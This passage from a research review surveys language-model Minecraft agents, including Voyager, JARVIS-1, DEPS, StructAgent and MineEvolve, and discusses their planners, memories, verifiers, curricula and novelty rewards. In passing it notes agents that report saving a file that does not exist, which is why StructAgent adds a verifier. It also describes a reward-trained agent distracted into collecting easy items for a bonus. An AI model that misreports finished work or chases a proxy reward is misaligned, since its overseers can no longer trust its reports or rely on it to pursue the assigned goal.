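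If control is the bottleneck, a better planner should not help much, and an experiment in *MineEvolve* (2026) supports this. The paper reran DEPS on 70 tasks with newer language models, using STEVE-1 as the controller throughout. DEPS completed 28.90 percent of the tasks with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Flash and 31.69 percent with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On the hard tasks, which involve iron, redstone, diamond and armor, it completed 9.71 and 11.92 percent, respectively.

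However, the same experiment shows that an agent can complete more tasks even with the same poor controller. The MineEvolve agent, which used GPT-5.5 and that controller, completed 54.93 percent of all the tasks and 40.23 percent of the hard ones. It differs from DEPS mainly in the feedback it collects. After each sub-goal, it records changes in the inventory, the type of any failure, and whether the agent was stuck. For example, if the agent keeps moving around a block without collecting anything, the planner receives an instruction to clear the way or take another route.

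*MineEvolve* also tested a different planner, changing only the feedback it received. The success rate on the hard tasks was 27.06 percent when the agent recorded only whether a step had worked, 29.98 percent when the model wrote free-form reflections, and 37.13 percent with the detailed records. So a planner can work around some of its controller's weaknesses if it has enough information about them. The MineEvolve agent also keeps its lessons from one game to the next, which accounts for part of its lead over DEPS.

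### Taking the cow on the way to the water

The selector in DEPS judges distance from the agent's current state and keeps no record of what the agent passed earlier. Cheng and Chen (2026), in *WISE*, combined the choice of the next goal with a memory. As their agent explores, GPT-4o looks at selected frames and records what is in them and what each thing is good for, such as a cow that can provide beef. A scheduler then gives every unfinished task a score:

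priority = 0.3U + 0.5A + 0.2(1 − N)

U is the task's place in the original list, from 1 for the first task to 0 for the last. A is 1 if the memory holds something that serves the task and 0 otherwise. N is the distance to that thing, scaled from 0 to 1, or 1 if the agent has no location to go to. The agent does the task with the highest score, interrupting another task if necessary.

Cheng and Chen use the example of an agent that has to find water, collect logs and obtain beef, in that order. If it has found neither water nor trees, water scores 0.3 and logs 0.15. If a cow then turns up beside the agent, beef scores 0.7, so the agent kills the cow first. But if the memory already linked a pond to the water task, water would score at least 0.8 and the agent would walk past the cow, no matter how close it was.

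Cheng and Chen compared WISE with MrSteve, an earlier agent that remembers what it saw and where but follows a fixed task order. Both work from the game's images and use STEVE-1 to carry out instructions. When the agent had to collect three resources in any order, WISE succeeded in 77 percent of games and MrSteve in 33 percent. Successful games took WISE 4,620 steps on average and MrSteve 8,040. When the agent had to collect one resource, then another, and then return to where it had found the first, the success rates were 62 percent for WISE and 32 percent for MrSteve. On a list of five tasks, they were 56 and 16 percent.

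Most of that advantage came from the memory. Without the scheduler, WISE succeeded in 62 percent of the three-resource games, but with the memory graph replaced by plain image matching, its success rate fell to 31 percent. Distance by itself was also a poor guide. When Cheng and Chen raised its weight from 0.2 to 0.5 and lowered the weight on relevance to compensate, success dropped to 56 percent because the agent went after things that were close but less useful. All the collecting tests used a single map, so it is unclear how well these weights would work on other maps. Cheng and Chen did not test DEPS.

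The scheduler scores only the tasks on the list. The agent detours for the cow because beef is on that list. If beef were not listed, the cow would have no effect on what the agent did next.

### Checking that a subgoal is really done

To repair a plan, DEPS first has to detect a failure, which it does by watching the inventory for the item that each sub-goal should produce. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made this kind of check central to *StructAgent*, which they built mainly for office and web tasks on a computer, where an agent may report that it has saved a file when no such file exists. The planner and the controller can propose that a step is finished, but only a separate verifier can mark it as verified. The verifier can also withdraw that status if later evidence contradicts it.

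In the Minecraft version, each sub-goal consists of a verb, an item and a number, such as "craft, iron pickaxe, 1". The agent moves to the next sub-goal when the inventory contains that number of the item. GPT-4o does the planning, STEVE-1 moves the character, and scripts from JARVIS-1, a later agent that extends DEPS, handle crafting and smelting. The planner also receives a ready-made plan for the target item, taken from a graph of 613 items and their recipes, without the steps that the inventory already covers.

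Wu and colleagues compared the results with the published scores of Optimus-1. Success rates are in percent:

| Tier | StructAgent | Optimus-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wood | 100 | 99 |
| Stone | 70 | 92 |
| Iron | 65 | 47 |
| Gold | 86 | 9 |
| Redstone | 57 | 25 |
| Average | 76 | 59 |

StructAgent did better on tasks with long chains of steps and worse on stone tasks. Wu and colleagues did not run the diamond or armor tasks, and their task groups were small, with seven tasks each for gold and redstone.

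It is hard to say how much the checking contributed, because no Minecraft experiment tested the system without the verifier. The only one that removed part of the system concerned the recipe graph. The agent looked for similar past successes first and consulted the graph only if it found none. Since it had succeeded at stone tasks but never at iron ones, it kept retrieving stone plans, and its own plans stopped at wood or stone items. It failed all 17 iron tasks, but completed 11 when the graph's plan was always in the prompt. This is strong evidence for giving the planner correct recipes, as GITM does.

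The failures also show the limits of checking. On iron tasks and above, the most common failure came from a crafting script that calculated cursor movements without using the screen image. It missed the squares of the crafting grid and tried again, sometimes more than a hundred times, until the game ended. The verifier correctly reported the missing item each time but could not fix the script. In other runs, the agent made a crafting table, set it down and wandered off. The inventory check had correctly passed the table when the agent made it, but that didn't help once the table was out of reach.

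A third kind of failure came from the recipe graph, which people had prepared using worst-case amounts. A plan might ask for 11 cobblestone when the agent already had 10, which would have been enough, and the agent would then go and mine more.

### Planning as a bottleneck

Wang and colleagues list explicit planning as a limitation of DEPS because the "planning bottleneck" could keep the system from scaling up. They suggest "amortizing" the planning, which means training a single network to go straight from a goal to actions, with the planning done inside its weights. Parts of DEPS already work this way. The selector learned from recorded play to estimate which resource is nearest, and the plan doesn't explain its estimates.

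A single trained network would make it harder to know why an agent gathers things. A person can check the number of logs in a DEPS plan against the recipe, but a trained network might collect the same logs without writing the number anywhere. To find out when it would stop, a person would have to watch it, preferably in situations its training did not cover.

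## Storing what worked: Voyager's skill library and JARVIS-1's memory

DEPS starts every game with the same prompt. Its planner may work out in one game that a furnace takes eight cobblestone, but it can get the number wrong in the next because the correction was only in the first game's prompt. Voyager and JARVIS-1, both from 2023, keep what worked and look it up later. Voyager stores programs, while JARVIS-1 stores each plan with an image of the situation in which it worked.

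### One task in Voyager

Voyager uses GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, to propose tasks one after another and to write its Mineflayer programs. Suppose the task is to craft a stone shovel, which takes two sticks and a piece of cobblestone, and the character has no sticks.

1. **Retrieve.** The cheaper GPT-3.5 writes some general advice on making a stone shovel. Voyager adds the latest messages from the game, turns the text into an embedding, and finds the five saved programs whose descriptions have the closest embeddings.
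2. **Write.** GPT-4 receives those five programs, a set of ready-made functions for jobs such as mining a block or smelting, and a description of the character's inventory, health and surroundings. It writes a plan and then a program.
3. **Run.** The program runs in the game. The ready-made functions report problems as chat messages, in this case that the shovel needs two more sticks and the sticks need two more planks. If the program crashes, Voyager also records the error.
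4. **Judge.** A second copy of GPT-4 receives the task and the character's state. It decides whether the task is done and, if not, suggests what to do.
5. **Repeat or save.** After a failure, GPT-4 receives the messages, errors and suggestions and rewrites the program. In the shovel example, the new version counts sticks and planks and cuts down a tree if it finds too few. After four failed rounds, Voyager lists the task as failed and moves on. After a success, GPT-3.5 describes the program in at most six sentences, and Voyager saves the program under the embedding of that description.

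Error messages can also correct GPT-4's mistakes about the game. GPT-4 once tried to make an "acacia axe" and got an error because no such item exists, so it used the acacia planks to make a wooden axe.

The judge works from text, mainly the final inventory. Its prompt includes sample judgments in which four logs satisfy a task to mine three, and a piece of rotten flesh counts as proof of killing a zombie. Flesh left over from an earlier fight would presumably pass too. This check suits gathering and crafting, where the goal is an item, but it is less reliable elsewhere. Wang and colleagues report that the judge sometimes failed to recognise spider string as proof of beating a spider.

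### Gathering inside the saved programs

The code-writing prompt tells GPT-4 that other programs will reuse its function, so it should not assume much about the inventory. GPT-4 should "always check whether you have the required items before using them" and, if something is missing, "first collect the required items".

A saved program in Voyager tends to include the steps for gathering the materials it needs. A sample program for mining cobblestone first looks for a wooden pickaxe and, if there is none, calls another program to make one. The program for making planks mines a log if the inventory has none. One call can therefore send the character to a tree even if GPT-4 didn't mention wood in its current plan. GITM writes out its whole recipe tree before the agent moves, whereas Voyager spreads the same tree across the "if" statements of many programs and runs a branch only when something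 is missing.

GPT-4 did not always follow the instruction. Wang and colleagues print five saved programs, three of which gather or make a missing log, fishing rod or furnace. The furnace program then smelts five pieces of iron without checking that the character has any iron or coal. The other two assume the character already has an iron pickaxe or a bucket.

The planks program also has a bug in its gathering step. It looks up which type of log is in the inventory, mines a log if it finds none, and then uses the result of the first lookup to pick the matching type of plank. If the inventory starts without logs, that result is empty, so the program mines a log and then tries to craft an item with no name. The judge checks only the outcome of one run, so a branch that the run didn't execute can enter the library untested.

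Programs in the library also keep their quantities. The sample cobblestone program mines eight blocks however many the character already has, and the saved programs have names such as "smeltFiveRawIron" and "catchFiveFishSafely". Unless GPT-4 changes the number, an agent that reuses one of these programs repeats an amount that worked before, which can be more than its new goal requires. The number is written in the program, so anyone can read and change it.

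### What the library added

In the main experiment, Voyager and several other agents explored for up to 160 rounds of prompting. The table shows the average number of rounds each agent needed to make its first tool of each material, with the number of successful runs out of three in brackets. AutoGPT is a general-purpose program that splits a goal into sub-goals.

| Agent | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
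|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 92 (3) | 94 (3) | 135 (3) | none |
| Voyager without its library | 7 (3) | 9 (3) | 29 (3) | none |
| Voyager | 6 (3) | 11 (3) | 21 (3) | 102 (1) |

Two simpler agents, ReAct and Reflexion, never made even a wooden tool. Voyager's skill library made little difference up to iron tools. Voyager made a diamond tool in one of three runs, and the version without the library made none in three, but that difference could easily be luck. The library mattered more in the later rounds, when the version without it no longer found new items as quickly as Voyager did. Over 160 rounds, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other agents.

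Wang and colleagues then emptied the inventory, moved the agents to a new world and gave them four tasks they had not done before, with a limit of 50 rounds:

| Agent | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | none | none | none | none |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 39 (1) | 30 (1) | none | 30 (2) |
| Voyager without its library | 36 (2) | 30 (3) | 27 (3) | 26 (3) |
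| Voyager | 19 (3) | 18 (3) | 21 (3) | 18 (3) |

Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts with the library and in 11 of 12 without it, but the library reduced the number of rounds by 22 to 47 percent. So writing, running and judging programs was enough to complete most of these tasks, and the library mainly made Voyager faster. The programs also helped another agent, AutoGPT, which went from no successes to four out of 12 when it received them.

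When Wang and colleagues removed the judge, the number of items the agent found fell by 73 percent, a larger drop than from removing any other source of feedback. Some of that drop probably came from wasted rounds. Without a judge, the agent spent all four rounds on every task, even those it finished in the first, so it could attempt at most 40 tasks in 160 rounds.

In a test of 309 lookups, retrieval ranked the right program first 80.2 percent of the time and in the top five 96.5 percent of the time. A prompt with only the closest match would have lacked the right program about one time in five.

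The library also depends on the model that writes it. The agent found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the code as when GPT-3.5 did. Even GPT-4 called functions that did not exist and tried to burn cobblestone as fuel.

### JARVIS-1 checks its plan before moving

*JARVIS-1* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2023) shares many of its researchers with DEPS. It keeps the basic design of DEPS, with a language model from OpenAI as the planner, and adds sight, a check on each plan and a memory. For sight, the agent uses MineCLIP, a network that scores how well an image of the game matches a sentence. The agent compares the screen with about a thousand stored sentences, such as one about sheep on an acacia plain, and adds the best matches to the planner's prompt. STEVE-1 does the mining, while crafting and smelting each take a single command.

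Before the agent moves, the planner runs a self-check, going through its plan line by line and writing down what the inventory should contain after each step. The example in its prompt is a plan for a wooden axe. Three logs become twelve planks, and two of those become four sticks, which leaves ten planks. The next step crafts the axe without a crafting table, so the model reports that this step will fail.

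This is aimed at mistakes like those in the DEPS diamond run, where four of the seven repairs fixed simple arithmetic. Such mistakes are much easier to fix during planning than underground, where an agent that brought too little wood usually has to climb back to the surface. In JARVIS-1, unlike in GITM, the language model does the arithmetic, so errors can still get through.

If a step fails, JARVIS-1's planner explains the failure and writes a new plan, as in DEPS. Wang and colleagues call this self-explain. JARVIS-1 usually needed two or three rounds of replanning to find a working plan, compared with more than six for DEPS.

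### A memory keyed by task and image

When a plan succeeds, JARVIS-1 saves the task, the plan, and the situation, which includes an image of the game. The memory can hold several plans for the same task, such as one for making a wooden pickaxe that starts in a forest and another that starts in a savanna.

To find useful entries, the planner first works backwards from the task. An enchanting table requires a book, diamonds and obsidian, so the agent searches its memory for those sub-goals as well, down to a fixed depth. It keeps the entries whose task descriptions are close enough to the search text and sorts them by how much their images resemble the current screen:

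p(z | x) ∝ CLIP(s_z)ᵀ CLIP(s_x)

Here x is the current task, z is a memory entry, s_x is the current screen, and s_z is the image stored with the entry. CLIP turns each image into an embedding, and the formula multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds up the results. The total is larger when the images are more alike, which makes the entry more likely to be used.

The retrieved plans then affect the new plan, y:

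p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The sum runs over the best-matching entries, and each one influences the new plan in proportion to how well it matches. In practice, the agent puts the retrieved plans into the prompt as examples, and the language model writes a single new plan.

JARVIS-1 filled its memory by practising on tasks that the language model picked from a list. Several copies of the agent played at once in separate worlds and shared one memory.

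### Results on about 200 tasks

Wang and colleagues tested JARVIS-1 on what they describe as more than 200 tasks, although the eleven groups in their summary add up to 190. They played about 30 games or more per task. The rules were gentler than in the normal game, with no monsters, permanent daylight and no loss of items on death. Outside the two wooden groups, the agent also started almost every task with an iron axe, which cuts wood quickly but is no use for mining ore. The table gives average success rates in percent:

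| Task group | Tasks | Time limit (minutes) | DEPS | JARVIS-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 34 | 10 | 80.23 | 88.84 |
| Other types of wood | 43 | 10 | 68.75 | 76.78 |
| Stone | 10 | 10 | 69.27 | 88.69 |
| Iron | 22 | 10 | 16.92 | 34.63 |
| Gold | 9 | 30 | 2.20 | 6.85 |
| Diamond | 7 | 30 | 2.42 | 8.99 |
| Redstone | 7 | 30 | 6.02 | 17.51 |
| Blocks | 15 | 10 to 30 | 58.02 | 80.34 |
| Armor | 17 | 10 to 30 | 3.71 | 13.44 |
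| Decoration | 17 | 10 | 29.59 | 46.67 |
| Food | 9 | 10 | 22.85 | 46.75 |

JARVIS-1 did better than DEPS in every group, and its advantage grew with the number of steps. It succeeded 1.1 times as often on the first group, wooden items, twice as often on iron and 3.7 times as often on diamond. JARVIS-1 found a diamond in 9.2 percent of 728 games and made a diamond pickaxe in 6.2 percent of 692, more often than the reward-trained VPT.

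This comparison does not show how much the memory contributed, because JARVIS-1 also had the self-check and visual input. A second experiment varied only the size of the memory. Success rose for all the key items on the technology tree as the memory grew to 425 successful games over four rounds of practice. A third experiment compared ways of searching the memory. Searching by the task's text alone worked worst, working backwards through the sub-goals helped, and adding the image helped further.

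JARVIS-1 performed almost equally well with ChatGPT and GPT-4 as its planner, whereas Voyager did far worse with the weaker model. A plan is much easier to write than a working program, and JARVIS-1's memory supplies examples. The controller, STEVE-1, probably also hid some of the difference between the models. Wang and colleagues report that failures on the diamond tasks often occurred because STEVE-1 could not carry out the planner's instructions reliably.

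That limit remained with a newer planner. *MineEvolve* also reran JARVIS-1 with GPT-5.5 on the same 70 tasks as DEPS, starting from an empty inventory. JARVIS-1 completed 44.01 percent of them, about 12 percentage points more than DEPS, keeping its advantage. But its success rate on the diamond tasks was only 10.34 percent, close to the 2023 figure.

### Programs and plans compared

A Voyager program contains everything needed to do a task, from finding a tree to crafting the item. Any agent with the same functions can run it, which is why AutoGPT could use the library straight away, but an agent with only a screen and a keyboard could not. A JARVIS-1 plan is a short list of goals that covers what to mine but not how, so it could be given to a different controller. It can also help with related tasks. For example, a plan for a diamond pickaxe is a good starting point for a diamond axe because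 the two need almost the same materials.

Stored programs and stored plans also fail in different ways. A program can fail because of a wrong item name, a fixed quantity or an untested branch, and it will keep failing the same way until GPT-4 rewrites it. A plan is more flexible because the language model adapts it before use, but the model can introduce new mistakes when it does. Even a correct plan fails if the controller cannot find the ore.

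Like GITM, Voyager and JARVIS-1 do not change any model's weights. Both use OpenAI's models over the internet, without access to the weights, and STEVE-1 stays fixed too. Only the text in the prompt changes. Learning is fast because one success is enough to save a program or a plan. New entries also do not overwrite old ones, as further training can. The learning is reversible, since deleting the saved entries returns the agent to where it started.

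Storing what worked does not improve the agent's underlying abilities. STEVE-1 was no better at mining iron after 425 successful games than before the first. A saved lesson also has no effect if the search fails to find it. The stored text still helps explain why an agent gathered something, because it shows which program or plan the agent was following, but it does not show why the language model chose that program or plan.

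### Turning failures into rules

Voyager keeps a list of tasks it failed, and JARVIS-1 saves only its successes. *MineEvolve* describes an agent that also writes rules, called remedies, based on its failures. A skill lists the steps that worked, what the agent needs before starting and how to check the result. A remedy gives the type of failure, the situation in which it occurs and what to do about it. One remedy is to clear a blocked path or take another route.

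To detect that it is stuck, the agent calculates a progress score for each sub-goal:

progress = λ₁ · Var(x) / (ε₁ + Var(x)) + λ₂ · |Δv| / (ε₂ + |Δv|) + λ₃ · G

Var(x) measures how much the character's position varied, |Δv| is the total change in the inventory, G is progress on the sub-goal, such as smelting, and the λs are weights. The ε in each fraction is a constant that keeps the fraction between 0 and 1. If ε₂ were 1, collecting one item would give 0.5 and collecting nine would give 0.9. The agent counts as stuck when the score is low and the sub-goal is unfinished.

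Wandering in a wide circle and picking up dirt both raise the score, so an agent looking for iron could seem to be making progress while filling its inventory with things it did not need.

The agent writes a remedy only after it gets stuck or fails repeatedly, so one accident does not become a rule. It then checks that the remedy is complete, feasible for the controller and consistent with well-supported rules. It rejects vague advice such as "try again". When it later repairs a plan, it keeps the finished steps and rewrites the rest.

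On the hard tasks, an agent with only remedies did better than one with only skills, and an agent with both did best. That makes sense for long tasks, where a language model can already produce most of the steps from its training but needs help when something goes wrong.

In a further experiment, the researchers froze the stored knowledge after different amounts of practice and tested the agent on hard tasks that it had not practised. Success rose from 25.1 percent with nothing stored to 29.7 percent after 50 games, 33.5 percent after 200 and 35.0 percent after 400, when the agent had 143 skills and 191 remedies. The gains got smaller with practice. With free-form written reflections instead, success reached only 29.6 percent after 400 games.

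Knowledge from easier tasks also helped the agent with diamond tasks. With no stored knowledge, it succeeded in 2.9 percent of games on seven diamond tasks. This rose to 13.9 percent after practice on diamond tasks alone, 16.4 percent after practice only on easier tasks, from wood to redstone, and 17.6 percent after an equal mix of the two. An agent that starts with diamond tasks rarely gets far enough to learn much about diamonds, but on easier tasks it learns about tools and smelting, which diamond tasks also require.

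### When experience does not carry over

Some of the same researchers later built a stricter test. Voyager's test in a new world compared an agent with a library to one without, but did not try an irrelevant library. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MC-EvoBench*, let an agent practise, froze whatever it had stored, reset the world and the inventory, and then gave it a new task. The practice was on related tasks, unrelated tasks, or related tasks in a scrambled order, and a fourth version of the agent had no practice. The table gives the average percentage of a task's stages that the agent completed over five runs:

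| New task | No practice | Related | Unrelated | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craft with a different type of wood | 40 | 40 | 20 | 50 |
| Make a different wooden tool | 32 | 20 | 16 | 24 |
| Make a different stone tool | 15 | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

Related practice never raised the percentage, and for the tools, the agent did best with no practice. But with only five runs, the differences could easily be due to chance.

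The agent had little to learn from. Practice lasted between 45 seconds and three minutes of game time, and even on the related tasks the agent completed at most 15 percent of the stages. Each stage had a limit of 22.5 seconds. Even with 30 seconds, the DEPS controller obtained an oak log only 39 percent of the time. In a separate test of several agents without any practice, the best three configurations reached planks in 20 to 23 of 42 attempts and a crafting table in at most two.

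Song and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to the agents and budgets they tested. Their result is good evidence that storing successes helps an agent little if it almost never succeeds, but weak evidence against memory in general.

Stronger agents have more to store. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *EvolvingBrain*, gave three 2026 models a library of skills built from their own practice, including "trap" skills that describe failures and how to recover from them. After practising on one set of Minecraft tasks, the agents took on 116 new ones, with the library frozen. The table gives the percentage of the new tasks that each model completed:

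| Model | No library | Library without trap skills | Full library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57.67 | 70.90 | 73.02 |
| Kimi K3 | 69.84 | 75.27 | 79.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.78 | 74.58 | 78.83 |

The full library raised success by 11.64 percentage points on average. The smallest model, Qwen, gained the most overall, but trap skills added about twice as much for the two stronger models as for Qwen.

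In one of the new tasks, Kimi K3 needed iron to make a piston. Without the library, it kept rewording its search for ore and ran out of its 60 rounds. With the library, it also failed to find iron at first and dug almost to bedrock, the unbreakable layer at the bottom of the world. It then retrieved a trap skill learned from ten earlier games, an instruction to stop at bedrock and search differently if its inventory has not changed. It finished the piston in 27 rounds.

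The best level of detail depended on the model. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen's success rate fell by 6.64 points when it could retrieve only general principles, while Kimi K3's fell by 5.19 points when it had to use detailed step-by-step skills. A stronger model seems to work out the details better by itself, so a person reading its library would learn less about why it gathered what it did.

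## Choosing the next goal: curricula that favour new items

GITM and DEPS receive their goals from people. Voyager chooses its own, as does JARVIS-1 while it practises. In these two agents, a language model writes the curriculum, the sequence of goals the agent works through. A curriculum that favours new items keeps sending the agent out for materials, so it matters whether that preference came from the model or from the people who built the agent.

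### What GPT-4 sees before it picks a task

Before each task, Voyager gives GPT-4 a description of the character's situation and lists of the tasks it has completed and failed. GPT-4 writes out its reasoning and then names one task. Wang and colleagues add information to this prompt gradually, as the agent completes more tasks:

| Tasks completed | What the prompt now includes |
|---|---|
| 0 | Position, equipment, nearby blocks, and a short inventory (wood, planks, sticks, crafting table, furnace, dirt, coal, pickaxes, swords, axes) |
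| 5 | Nearby animals, monsters and villagers |
| 7 | The full inventory |
| 10 | The type of landscape, and other blocks seen recently |
| 15 | Health, hunger, time of day, and background questions with answers |

GPT-3.5 writes the background questions, such as which ores a sparse jungle has, and answers them, using a Minecraft wiki if one is available.

The schedule keeps the early tasks simple, but it also limits which needs GPT-4 can respond to. For the first 15 tasks, GPT-4 isn't told whether the character is hungry, hurt or out after dark, but it is always told how much wood and coal there is, so nearly all the shortages it can respond to are of materials.

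GPT-4 occasionally asked for things the game did not have, such as a copper sword.

### The rules for a good task

The prompt begins with the overall goal to "discover as many diverse things as possible". GPT-4 should also aim for a wide variety of completed tasks and for playing Minecraft better than anyone else. Eight rules follow. Each task must be a short phrase such as "Mine [quantity] [block]", with other examples starting with craft, smelt, kill, cook and equip. A task should not be too hard for the agent's current skills and supplies.

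The next task should also be "novel and interesting", by which Wang and colleagues mean that the agent should look for rare resources, upgrade its equipment with better materials, and avoid repeating tasks. GPT-4 may repeat a task only if the agent needs more of something for a harder one.

Another rule forbids building or digging a shelter, even at night, because the player wants to explore and doesn't "want to stay in one place". The last rule excludes all building, placing, planting and trading, because Voyager's judge receives only text and cannot check, for example, whether four torches are on the wall.

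Together, these rules leave GPT-4 little to propose except obtaining items. Mining, crafting, smelting and cooking all add a new item to the inventory, and killing an animal or monster usually does too. Voyager cannot choose to plant wheat or build a house, as a human player might.

The rules still favour variety over quantity. A tenth iron ingot adds no variety, so the rules give GPT-4 a reason to request one only when another item requires it.

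### Sixty-three items

Voyager's 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting are an average over three runs. Wang and colleagues print the full list for every run, and counting the entries gives these totals:

| Agent | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Reflexion | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| AutoGPT | 11 | 22 | 25 |
| Voyager | 63 | 58 | 67 |

Voyager collected 3.3 times as many items as AutoGPT, the best of the three other agents. All three had a similar instruction, to "explore the world and get as many items as possible", but collected far fewer items, so the instruction alone was not enough. Voyager also had a model that broke this vague aim into tasks it could manage next, as well as a judge and a skill library.

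The lists for every Voyager run include an iron helmet, chestplate, leggings, boots and shield. The four pieces of armour take 24 ingots, eight times as many as an iron pickaxe. AutoGPT made no armour in any run, although it had iron in two of them. The difference could come from an instruction to upgrade equipment, or AutoGPT may have been too slow to get as far as armour.

In one test, Wang and colleagues replaced the curriculum with tasks picked at random from 101 items that Voyager had obtained before. The agent found about four items, 93 percent fewer than with the original curriculum. An agent with an empty inventory might draw a diamond sword, fail four times, and then draw a golden helmet. This is good evidence that the order of tasks matters when the agent gives up after four rounds. It doesn't show that GPT-4 needed the rule about novelty, because no experiment removed only that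 rule.

A second version followed ten tasks written by a person, starting with three logs and ending with one diamond, and it also found fewer items than Voyager. That comparison is hardly fair, because the list covers only about a dozen items and could not have matched Voyager's count of different items even if the agent had completed every task.

### What the rest of the set-up adds

Other parts of Voyager have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues tell the judge that "exceeding the task requirements is also considered a success". If a program mines twenty logs for a task that required three, the agent passes and saves the program, with no penalty for the extra seventeen.

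Voyager also keeps its inventory when it dies, and it reappears on nearby ground. In the ordinary game, the risk of losing items gives players a reason to store valuables in a chest, stay indoors at night and build a shelter. Voyager can carry all its iron into a cave without that risk.

One of the judge's sample cases deals with surplus items. The task is to put useless items in a chest, and the judge fails the agent because 28 of its 36 inventory slots are still in use, above the limit of 20. The recommended fix is to store more, including the copper block and the leather. The agent can fetch the stored items later.

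Most of Voyager's acquisitiveness came from the people who designed it. They set the aim, asked for rare resources and better equipment, ruled out most other ways to play, removed the penalty for dying, and scored the result by counting items. GPT-4 contributed knowledge of the game, which it used to work out what was within reach and what to do first. Voyager is strong evidence that a language model can carry out an instruction to acquire things, but it is weak evidence that a model would do so without one, and no evidence that it wouldn't. Testing this would require running the same agent with a neutral goal, or at least a different one.

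### The same agent, told to build

The closest work to that experiment came two years later. *VoyagerVision* (Smyth and Suglia, 2025) replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model that accepts images, and gave the agent screenshots of the game. The judge could now take images of structures as input, so there was no longer a technical reason to forbid building.

They also rewrote the prompt that chooses tasks, changing the overall goal to "build as many diverse things as possible". The new prompt drops the rules about rare resources, better equipment and shelter, and each task should be a small step beyond what the agent has built before. Over 12 runs of 50 rounds, the agent completed an average of 2.75 different structures and succeeded at 39 percent of the building tasks it attempted. Most of the structures were simple, comparable to a pole or a short staircase.

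The agent still gathered, but now mainly to get wood and other blocks for the next structure. The prompt also required it to have at least 16 blocks of dirt for scaffolding before it built anything.

In VoyagerVision, agents start by collecting a log whether their goal is building or discovery, but this doesn't demonstrate instrumental convergence because Smyth and Suglia fixed that first task and also wrote the dirt rule. The experiment does show that new instructions, together with screenshots, turned gathering from the aim into a means. It doesn't show whether the agent gathered less overall, because Smyth and Suglia left gathering tasks out of the score.

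Smyth and Suglia also ran GPT-4o with almost the original Voyager prompts. It took 11 rounds to make a wooden pickaxe, compared with 6 in the original experiment, and it made an iron pickaxe in only two of three runs. They suspect that the prompts suited GPT-4 better. With three runs each, the difference could also be partly luck.

### JARVIS-1's choice of practice

JARVIS-1 chooses tasks only for practice, from a pool that people prepared. In each round, its language model picks a batch of tasks based on the agent's current abilities. Wang and colleagues report that the choices roughly followed the technology tree, from wood upwards.

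They compared this curriculum with a human-written one and one in random order. The agent practised on each curriculum for four rounds, then had 60 minutes of game time to make a diamond pickaxe. The agent that had practised on the model's choices did best and finished soonest. Its success rate was 6.2 percent at 20 minutes and 12.5 percent at 60 minutes.

This is a better test of a curriculum than Voyager's, because the final task was the same for every agent and did not depend on how many different items the agent had found. The random order also did less harm than it did in Voyager. This makes sense because JARVIS-1 plans each task back to its raw materials, so a task that comes too early wastes only that attempt.

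### Two meanings of "reward"

Voyager's prompt includes an instruction to seek novelty, and the researchers score the agent on it, but new discoveries don't change GPT-4's weights. When Voyager finds its first piece of lapis lazuli, a list in the prompt gets longer and a count on the researchers' chart goes up by one. People often describe this as rewarding the agent for novelty, and Wang and colleagues compare its curriculum to novelty search, a family of algorithms that favour behaviour unlike anything seen before.

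In reinforcement learning, a reward for novelty changes the agent's weights. An agent rewarded for finding lapis for the first time becomes more likely to repeat the actions that came before the find, in that game and in later ones. Deleting a sentence from a prompt would not undo this, though it would remove a prompted instruction to seek new items.

Voyager and an agent that learned from reward can end up with the same full inventory. A person could stop Voyager from collecting rare items by editing one rule, but would probably have to retrain the other agent.

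### Paying for new items in Minecraft

Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tested several such rewards in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021), two years before Voyager. Their agent played a game called Simon Says, in which it received the name of one of 107 Minecraft items and earned a reward of 1 if it obtained the item within five minutes.

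With that reward alone, the agent learned to obtain only 17 items, counting an item as learned if the agent succeeded at least 5 percent of the time. All 17, including dirt, saplings and wooden tools, could be obtained on the surface. An agent that finds iron by chance learns nothing from it unless iron was its assigned goal.

The researchers therefore added a bonus for collecting any of the items, whatever the current assignment. The Nth copy of an item earned 0.5ᴺ, so the first copy was worth 0.5 and the second 0.25, and the total for one item could never exceed 1. A copy counted only if it gave the agent more of the item than it had held at any earlier point in the episode, so the agent could not earn the bonus repeatedly by dropping a block and picking it up again.

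| What the agent trained on | Items learned, out of 107 |
|---|---|
| Reward for the assigned item only | 17 |
| Added: bonus for any item | 43 |
| Changed: bonus only for items it could not yet obtain reliably | about 70 |
| Added: assignments chosen by learning progress | 82 |

Each row comes from a single run, since each run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors.

Kanitscheider and colleagues write that the bonus for every item distracted the agent from its task. They multiplied the bonus by 0.05 before adding it to the main reward, so the first copy of an item was worth 0.025, and an agent that picked up one of each of the 24 surface items would earn 0.6. If the task was to find a diamond, which the agent had almost no chance of doing, it would earn far more reward by collecting dirt and saplings than by looking for one.

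This habit would distinguish reward-trained gathering from planned gathering. Kanitscheider and colleagues did not measure how often it happened, but they designed the next version to prevent it. The agent stopped receiving a bonus for an item once it could obtain that item on request at least 10 percent of the time. The bonus returned if the success rate later fell.

According to Kanitscheider and colleagues, this agent first learned from the bonus to obtain a new item regardless of the assignment, and only then learned from the main reward to obtain it when asked.

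### Measuring learning progress

The last row of the table changed the assignments themselves. Picking items at random wastes time on those the agent has mastered and those it has no hope of getting. Kanitscheider and colleagues instead picked mostly items on which its success rate was changing:

progress = |f(p_fast) − f(p_slow)|, where f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p))

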